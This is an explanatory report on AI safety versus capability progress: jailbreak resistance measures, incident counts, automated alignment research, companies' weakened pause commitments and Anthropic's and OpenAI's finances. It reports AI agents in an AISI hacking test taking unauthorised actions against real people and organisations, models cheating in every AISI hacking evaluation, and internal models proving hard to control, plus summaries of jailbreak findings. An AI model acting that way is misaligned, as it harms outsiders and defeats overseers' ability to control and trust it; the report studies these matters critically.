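The work needed to break a safeguard is a better measure. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of attempts by its own experts. They found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they tested, but finding one had become harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a method that extracted answers about biological weapons from one leading model. Doing the same with another model released six months later took more than seven hours and a new technique.

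That is a 40-fold improvement in half a year. Over the same period, the length of hacking tasks that models could finish was doubling about every eight months. These figures don't show that safety work was ahead, because they measure different things and the first compares only two models on the most heavily defended subject. AISI found much less progress elsewhere. Simple, publicly available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, and a model that was well defended on biology was often easy to jailbreak on other subjects.

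The strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much its developer had invested in them. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. This makes resistance to attack a good measure of safety by the standard of Ren and colleagues. It also means that safeguards do not automatically improve as models become more capable.

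FAR.AI, a research organisation, found the same unevenness in July 2026 when it worked out what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack from four leading models. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI then wrote a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use. So part of the gap exists because some companies have not adopted existing methods, rather than because research is lacking.

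An attacker needs only one sufficiently capable model with weak safeguards. Strong safeguards on the best models still delay attackers, since those models have abilities that others lack, but the delay is getting shorter. In July 2026 AISI reported that new open-weight models had the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Since refusals are easy to remove from open-weight models, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model may keep a dangerous ability from the public for only half a year. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the data before training. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found that it worked, although further training might restore what the model had missed.

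Hours of expert effort may also stop being a good measure of a safeguard's strength. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break may take them very little of their own time.

Meanwhile, capability has advanced quickly. The 2025 trends report describes a practice network with nine targets, in which models could increasingly reach the easiest of the first three but usually failed at the next two. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that, a year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest network AISI had built. AISI has not published an equally broad update on safeguards, so nobody can tell from public data whether they improved as much in that year.

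### Incidents and repairs

Reports of harm are rising. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each case by hand, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year before 2022. A separate OECD monitor, which collects news stories automatically, recorded a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026.

Recorded incidents grew by 55% in a year when computing capacity may have tripled, so the counts can't show whether AI became more or less safe per use. The hand-reviewed database also leans towards stories in English. Both counts are poor measures of the harms that Strauss and colleagues say companies neglect, such as gradual dependence on a chatbot, which seldom makes the news.

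In the company survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, but incident results did not improve. The share reporting an incident stayed at 8%, and among those businesses, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The share of them rating their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. A company with a new policy may be better at noticing incidents and may judge its response more strictly, so these figures don't show that the policies failed.

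In some more recent incidents, AI systems acted against their instructions. On 28 July 2026 staff at AISI noticed unusual data leaving their research systems during a routine hacking test. They had run the same exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs (8%), according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters, so 8% is not the rate to expect in normal use. Although AISI specialises in such risks, it found out only after the agents had acted.

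AI also finds security flaws in other people's software, which is defensive work if someone then repairs them. So far, repairs are lagging. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). That is a repair rate of about 4%. Some of the reports were probably recent, and volunteers maintain much of the world's software.

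Repairs can be much faster where one company owns the code and has the staff. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Attackers also use only a small fraction of known flaws. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that this fraction had stayed near 1.4% while the total passed 100,000. Because the total doubled, the number of flaws that attackers used also about doubled.

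### When AI does the research

Some parts of research may be easier to automate than others, just as finding a flaw is easier to automate than getting it fixed. AI agents can now do a good deal of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) set agents at Anthropic to work on ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each fault came with a way to measure it, so an agent could try a method, check the result and try again.

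Models do much worse when they have to judge an idea that nobody has tested. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. A model guessing at random on 92 pairs would have roughly a 1-in-25 chance of doing that well, and the chance that at least one model does so by luck rises when several are tested. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

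Capability research often has the quick feedback that judging proposals lacks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models choose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing power for its experiments that the best attempt by any of 24 human experts needed. This efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025, a rate that would multiply it by 16 in a year if it continued.

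*TASTE* and *TasteVal* are both meant to measure research judgement, but they give opposite impressions. The most likely reason is that a model in *TasteVal* gets the results of its experiments, while a model in *TASTE* gets only two proposals. Another possible reason is that *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who often disagree among themselves, and a model could be right when the experts are wrong. Checking this would require carrying out the rejected proposals.

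If the first explanation is correct, automation will speed up capability work but only some safety work. Suppose AI makes research four times faster wherever there is a score to improve, and that nearly all capability research has such a score but only half of safety research does. Capability research would then run at about four times its old speed and safety research at an average of two and a half times. That average overstates progress in safety, because fast work on sycophancy does not answer the questions in the slow half, such as whether a method that works on today's models will work on one that can deceive its testers.

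People could move to the slow half, since agents would be doing the rest. They could also make vague problems measurable so that agents can work on them, as happened with sycophancy. But an agent that works towards a score may learn to raise it without fixing the problem. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in every hacking evaluation it ran. As safety research comes to depend more on automated scoring, more of it will have to go into checking the scores.

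## Company records: what happened to voluntary safety commitments

Safety frameworks were supposed to make companies wait for safety work, and counts of papers and staff cannot show whether that ever happened. In a typical framework, a developer names dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promises to have certain safeguards in place before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. Several developers also promised to stop if the safeguards were not ready. A company that keeps such a promise will sometimes slow down, which does not happen according to the parallel claim.

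In July 2026, the American public radio station WBUR reported on the companies' retreat from these promises in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The study was the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI.

### How the review reached its verdict

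The institute collected company documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026. It also surveyed nine companies, five of which answered. It sorted the evidence into six domains containing 37 indicators, such as whistleblower protection and testing by outsiders. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, a co-author of several race models. Each expert graded the domains they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

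| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
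| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

(The review's own text gives OpenAI a C+ overall. A C+ normally starts at 2.3, so the score is on the border.)

This method is better for comparing companies at one date than for measuring change. Nobody coded the old and new frameworks clause by clause. The finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their promises to pause is based on the experts' written comments, so it needs checking against the frameworks.

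The grades also show why it is risky to judge companies by their broken promises. Anthropic's framework still got the best grade, even though one expert thought that the company's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had no promise to weaken because they have never published a framework of their own.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several of the experts on the grading panel are prominent in warning about advanced AI. A less worried panel might have given higher grades. Mistral told Axios that the review penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint about missing filters, but it doesn't explain Mistral's lack of a framework, because a company can test a model for dangerous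 abilities before release whatever its customers do afterwards.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic said at the time that the system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safety procedures. The company called its commitment to pause or delay perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on British government proposals. The version in force before the 2026 revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still began with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

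Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
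| Role of rivals | None in the main promise, though Anthropic could revise it if rivals made no similar promises | Anthropic will match its industry-wide recommendations when confident that other relevant developers are doing so |
| Future safeguards | Required at each safety level, with the higher levels largely undefined | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and does not treat as binding |
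| Reports | Occasional reports on safeguards | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quoted the condition about a lead: Anthropic will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This is close to how the leader behaves in the 2013 race model, where it takes only as much precaution as its lead allows.

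The new policy also defines catastrophe more narrowly. Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. The 2026 text addresses existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic moved its coverage of lesser disasters, starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, to a separate document written to comply with new laws.

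Anthropic's promises now vary with the danger. Its firmest promise concerns models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological weapons. For these, it expects to continuously meet the standard it recommends for the whole industry, using safeguards it has already found affordable. For models that could do the work of a large team of top researchers, it recommends security that would resist well-resourced attackers and controls that would bind even the company's chief executive, but its own plan consists of ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, better testing and published reports.

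Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and the company has stronger models by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had acted slowly and politics had turned towards competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that the highest levels called for. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

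Anthropic's underlying argument is that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Gan's model, in which one lab's restraint makes everyone safer, leaves out that loss. Anthropic's argument is a forecast, since the company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Nothing in its account suggests that it had been required to pause and refused.

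Critics saw a broken promise, and some, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that no safety commitment from an AI company is worth anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside Anthropic, says the policy had always warned that the company might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer admits that it was easy to think Anthropic had bound itself, an impression the company's own statements from 2023 encouraged. It is probably fairest to say that the promise always depended on what rivals did, and that Anthropic gave this condition a more prominent place in the policy in 2026.

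One part of the revision makes it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse. According to the Future of Life Institute, the April 2026 version lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that competitors already create. When that argument plays a major role, the board and an independent trust must both approve the decision. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it. Anthropic can also change these rules at will, and it lists three further versions between April and the end of May 2026.

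Anthropic also claims some success for the old policy. It says the policy pushed it to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, which it switched on in May 2025, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. Laws in California, New York and the European Union later made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. Anthropic cannot take all the credit for its rivals' frameworks, because the British government was urging companies to adopt them at about the same time. But even partial credit counts against the strongest form of the parallel claim, that one company's safety effort has no effect beyond that company.

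### OpenAI's computing power and its clause about rivals

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find a way, within four years, to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". That amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's computing power would shrink as the total grew. If OpenAI's capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year, the worldwide rate, the promised amount would have been about 6% of the total after one year and less than 2% after two.

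The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team had never received its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

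This is the clearest case of a company failing to deliver resources it had promised for safety. It is harder to say whether rivals were the reason. Demand for ChatGPT was enormous, so even a company with no competitors would have been tempted to give its scarce processors to paying customers. Internal politics may have mattered too, since Sutskever had voted to remove Altman in November 2023.

OpenAI continued safety research after it broke up the team. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had several safety teams, with projects on interpretability, deceptive behaviour and the automation of alignment research. But a list of teams doesn't measure results or show how much computing power the teams get.

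Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has explicitly allowed the company to adjust its safeguards in response to the risks from other developers' models. According to the Future of Life Institute, an adjustment must not increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and the remaining safeguards must still be more protective than the rival's.

There is a sensible case for such a clause. Suppose a rival releases an open-weight model that explains how to make a certain poison. A filter on OpenAI's equally capable model then stops very few poisoners, because they can use the rival's model, but it still blocks some chemistry students. Loosening the filter would help those students and add little risk.

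The last condition is weak because it ties OpenAI's standard to a rival's, so OpenAI's standard falls whenever the rival's does. If OpenAI's safeguard takes seven hours to break and a rival's takes ten minutes, OpenAI could weaken its own until it takes one hour and still offer better protection than the rival. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. Management can reject the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group, though a committee of the board can reverse management's decision. The promise to announce any adjustment is the most useful of the three conditions because outsiders can see whether OpenAI keeps it.

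In its older Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Under its 2025 framework, by contrast, a careless rival's release is a reason for OpenAI to relax its own safety requirements.

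### Google DeepMind and Meta

Under Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, the company would pause development or deployment, or add further protections, if a model reached a danger threshold before its safeguards were ready. The option to add protections instead of pausing made the promise weaker than Anthropic's from the beginning. In February 2025 Google added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. It reasoned that one company's security achieves much less if others leave their models easy to steal.

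The April 2026 version of Google's framework covers more dangers than the first, including manipulation and models that work against their operators. It also applies some safeguards to models that Google uses only internally. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave it credit for this but judged that Google had in effect voided its earlier promise to pause. The panel could not tell which body inside the company could halt a release against its executives' wishes, and the framework does not provide for an audit.

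Meta's record is similar. Its April 2026 framework adds loss of control as a category of danger and promises a public report with each major release. But it discloses no thresholds for chemical and biological risks, and the Chief AI Officer both oversees the safety assessments and approves releases. The panel concluded that Meta had also backed away from its promise to pause. Both companies' frameworks became more detailed, but their commitments to pause became weaker.

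Outside audits would make some of these promises easier to check. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leading American developers have agreed to hire safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

Companies also fail to keep some promises that they haven't rewritten. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online wiki, scores 16 companies on how fully they carried out voluntary commitments they made to the White House. The first seven to sign, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 44.6%. The average for protecting model weights, which are a model's trained parameters, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies rarely publish details of their security, so a company that scored zero may still be protecting its weights.

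### Did competition cause the changes?

The best evidence that competition mattered is the wording of the new commitments, which include conditions that a company without rivals would not need. Anthropic's delay lasts only as long as its lead over competitors, OpenAI can change its safeguards in response to other developers' models, and Google's adoption of its framework may depend on other developers.

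Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Such statements deserve some suspicion, because a company looks better blaming rivals than citing a wish for revenue. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years.

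Better knowledge of the risks explains some of Anthropic's changes. If fixed thresholds turn out to be ambiguous, it makes sense to require the company to argue that a model is safe instead. But ambiguity doesn't justify making a delay depend on the company's lead over competitors. It could equally justify stopping sooner, and Anthropic did apply stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model needed them.

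The argument that the early promises were unworkable has a similar problem, because it largely depends on companies being in a race. A company could keep a promise to pause until a safeguard exists even if the safeguard were years away, but doing so would be expensive. Some of the expense would fall on any company, since revenue would arrive later, but most of the losses Anthropic describes would come from pausing while competitors continued.

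A change in California law may help explain the softer language of 2026. The state now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives their lawyers a reason to prefer goals to firm promises. Anthropic does not mention this as a reason, however, and it cannot explain the conditions about rivals that Google and OpenAI adopted in February and April 2025, before California passed the law.

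Pressure from rivals is a more convincing explanation for Anthropic's revision of its scaling policy than pressure from the US government. The timing suggests government pressure, because the revision came during a dispute with the government over military uses of Anthropic's models. But that dispute was about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which are not among the policy's thresholds, and Anthropic did not give way on either.

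Two outside observers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted the retreat in July 2024. They argued that companies would discard scaling policies "once they become inconvenient", because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training would not tolerate lost returns. Their prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation made afterwards, but it doesn't single out competition as the cause, since investors in a monopoly want returns too. Every frontier developer also has rivals, so there is no company without competitive pressure to compare with the others. The records support the conclusion that competition shaped how the promises changed, but they don't show how much of the retreat would have happened without it.

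Competition law is another obstacle. Several developers say they would stop if the others did, but an agreement among competitors to pause could look like an illegal agreement to restrict output. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can keep companies from cooperating on safety. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what cooperation the law allows. If a company would fall behind by pausing alone and can't arrange a joint pause without legal risk, it can promise little besides transparency.

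### Pauses and delays

The strongest evidence against the parallel claim would be a company that stopped training because its own framework required it to. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports one such case. According to the article, OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns by trial and error) in August 2026, after cybersecurity researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework. The framework calls for a halt to development at that level. But the article comes from a minor news site, and without confirmation from OpenAI it is too weak to settle anything. By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so any pause did not delay this line of models for long.

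There is better evidence that companies have delayed releases. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic's restraint delayed Claude by almost a year, but it delayed the public's access to chatbots only until OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

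In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, then released it in early August. The delay was only a few weeks, but testing before release matters most for open-weight models because a developer cannot withdraw them once they are released.

In 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos, a model with a much larger lead over what the public could use. Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and in some cases it could write working attacks for less than $50 a run. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, in June, but the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos shows that a company under heavy competition will sometimes delay a valuable product. It also fits the company's new policy, which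 allows delay while it has a significant lead.

Delaying a model's release only partly slows capability work, because the developer can still use the model internally, and a model that is good at programming can help build its successor. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to internal use, and that OpenAI completed this testing only after a period of broad use by its own staff.

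### Warnings from inside

Employees can see these decisions being made, but their accounts are hard to check. According to Model Republic, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has acknowledged that the company was under real pressure when applying its policy, but said he does not believe it made unreasonable calls as a result. He is well placed to know, but he also has an interest in his employer's reputation.

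Staff who disagree with their employer take a risk by saying so, so their silence is poor evidence that they are satisfied with its safety work. Of the nine companies in the July review, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies. The experts found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging the company.

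In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the article, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. "Many" is imprecise, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a journalist. But the article describes the same concern at two competing companies, so a grievance against one employer is unlikely to explain it.

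The employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but the company would still have the model and benefit from it in its research. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

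## Market and court records: whether caution pays

A developer that holds back a model still has to pay for the computers it reserved to run it. Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, and must make some of the payments regardless of demand for its models. Its customers can cut their spending much faster than Anthropic can cut its own. Caution can therefore become expensive within months, while its benefits, such as trust or fewer lawsuits, usually take longer.

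### Spending first and earning later

Anthropic and OpenAI both spent far more than they earned in 2025. Anthropic's figures come from a draft prospectus, a document that describes a company's business and risks to potential investors. The draft leaked in September 2026, and Nolan summarised it in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (2026). OpenAI's figures come from audited accounts that journalists obtained, as reported in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

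| 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.06 billion | $20.92 billion |
| Net loss | $42 billion | $60.4 billion |

The operating loss is a better measure of how the business is doing than the net loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes a later net loss of about $80 billion mostly to an accounting effect, in which notes that convert into shares counted as a larger debt because Anthropic's shares had become more valuable. The gap between the 2025 operating and net losses probably has a similar cause.

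Anthropic and OpenAI spend much of their money on computing. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, or about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. OpenAI paid close to half of its $34 billion in costs to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power.

Anthropic's finances improved quickly in 2026. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. But its future computing and infrastructure obligations also grew. The September draft listed $518 billion, and Mills puts the total in the October filing at $750 billion. That is about 11 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic needs to keep growing to pay for what it has already ordered.

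Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's quarterly revenue by 10%, and the company delays it three months for extra testing. Based on its third-quarter revenue, the delay would cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion in sales. Its adjusted operating profit that quarter was about $1.8 billion, so if its costs stayed the same, the delay would use up nearly all of that profit.

Anthropic could survive that, since according to Mowshowitz it had $131 billion on hand even before it sold shares to the public. But managers who can afford a delay may still refuse one, and a board that has never budgeted for a delay will find it much harder to order one. To find out in advance whether managers would refuse, Sharma suggests in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) that boards ask the finance chief, before approving a launch, to work out what a 90-day delay would do to cash, customer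 contracts and staff pay.

Anthropic faces added pressure because its customers can leave. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of the largest have no long-term contract. Revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing for Anthropic. He blames several models that users disliked, data retention problems with Claude Fable, and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, none of which is related to Anthropic's weaker promise to pause.

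### Two share offerings

Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026. By the time the draft leaked, the company reportedly hoped for a valuation of more than $2 trillion and a listing after the November elections. The draft referred to "existential risks to humanity". Nolan noted that Anthropic was lobbying for an AI slowdown at the time and had launched a more powerful version of its Opus model the week before.

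The public version of Anthropic's prospectus, dated 26 October, contains 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It presents this to investors as a business risk, not a forecast. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of.

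The plans Anthropic described to investors are more revealing. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps because it wanted to look as normal as possible to investors.

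Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price passed $111 when trading opened on 19 November and soon settled around $97, as Tangermann reported in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026). The opening price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The offer price valued it at about $1.1 trillion, little more than half of what it had reportedly hoped for.

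Warnings of human extinction may have lowered the share price, but they did not stop investors from buying. There is no way to separate the warnings' effect on the price from that of fears of an AI bubble, which the Associated Press also mentions. An investor might reason that extinction would wipe out every other investment too, so the risk is no reason to prefer a different share. This is the race models' cancellation effect, applied to a shareholder instead of a firm.

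OpenAI postponed its own IPO. On 12 September, Sam Altman linked the delay to concerns about AI safety (Berkowitz and Phifer, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, 2026). He told Fortune that the company would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). Three days later, Garfinkle quoted him as saying it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (*Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026).

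Weak demand for the shares may also have contributed to the delay. In September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had cut this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Altman's stated reason may still be true, since fears about safety could themselves have put investors off. But while OpenAI postponed the share sale, it kept raising money and released GPT-6.2 Astra.

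### What a listing changes

Public shareholders would struggle to force Anthropic to pursue growth or to remove managers who sacrifice growth for safety, which are the usual worries. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an independent trust elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

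This structure limits the influence of cautious shareholders as well as impatient ones. Sharma notes that outside investors can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of a certain class of votes for a year and keep them throughout the case. In a company worth more than $1 trillion, that stake would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. A pension fund that thought Anthropic was neglecting safety could do little except sell its shares.

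The founders can ignore a shareholder vote, but investors can still exert pressure through the share price and by refusing to buy new shares. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing power than it has ordered. If it sells new shares to pay for that, a lower price will mean selling more of them to raise the same amount.

A stock market listing also forces a company to publish its accounts and risks, which helps outsiders check its promises. The public knows OpenAI's 2025 losses only because somebody leaked them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that this kind of disclosure has a large gap, because Anthropic describes the risks to its shareholders but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. His register of 103 AI risks includes the cases of a Dutch resident whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud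 and a Kenyan worker employed to label disturbing material. He wants Anthropic to file a second statement covering the risks to such people.

Delaware law already requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to report on how it serves the people it affects. Chakravorti complains that the company describes its efforts rather than the results. The prospectus exists to protect investors, so it unsurprisingly mentions harm to people outside the company only as a possible expense, but this is still a good example of an externality.

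### Whether customers and investors pay for safety

Investors have not visibly punished Anthropic for weakening its commitments. SaferAI, an independent group that rates developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post, compares those scores with a rise of more than $900 billion in Anthropic's value. In February 2026, the month it dropped its promise to pause, the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. By May its estimated value was $965 billion. But its sales were growing extremely fast over the same period, which could have hidden a modest penalty.

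Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* (2026) that safety now constrains Anthropic's value and is no longer a lasting advantage, because it brings legal exposure, slows some products and reduces the number of customers the company can serve. His main example is the dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Anthropic has warned that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also told investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026).

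These costs have not stopped Anthropic from growing. The dispute became public in February, and third-quarter revenue alone was more than three times the total for 2025. Dubach cites investor documents that projected $26 billion for 2026. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic took in more than that in the second and third quarters combined. So a developer can refuse an important customer and still prosper, at least while its products are good. The growth doesn't show that other customers rewarded the refusal, since they may simply have wanted a better coding tool.

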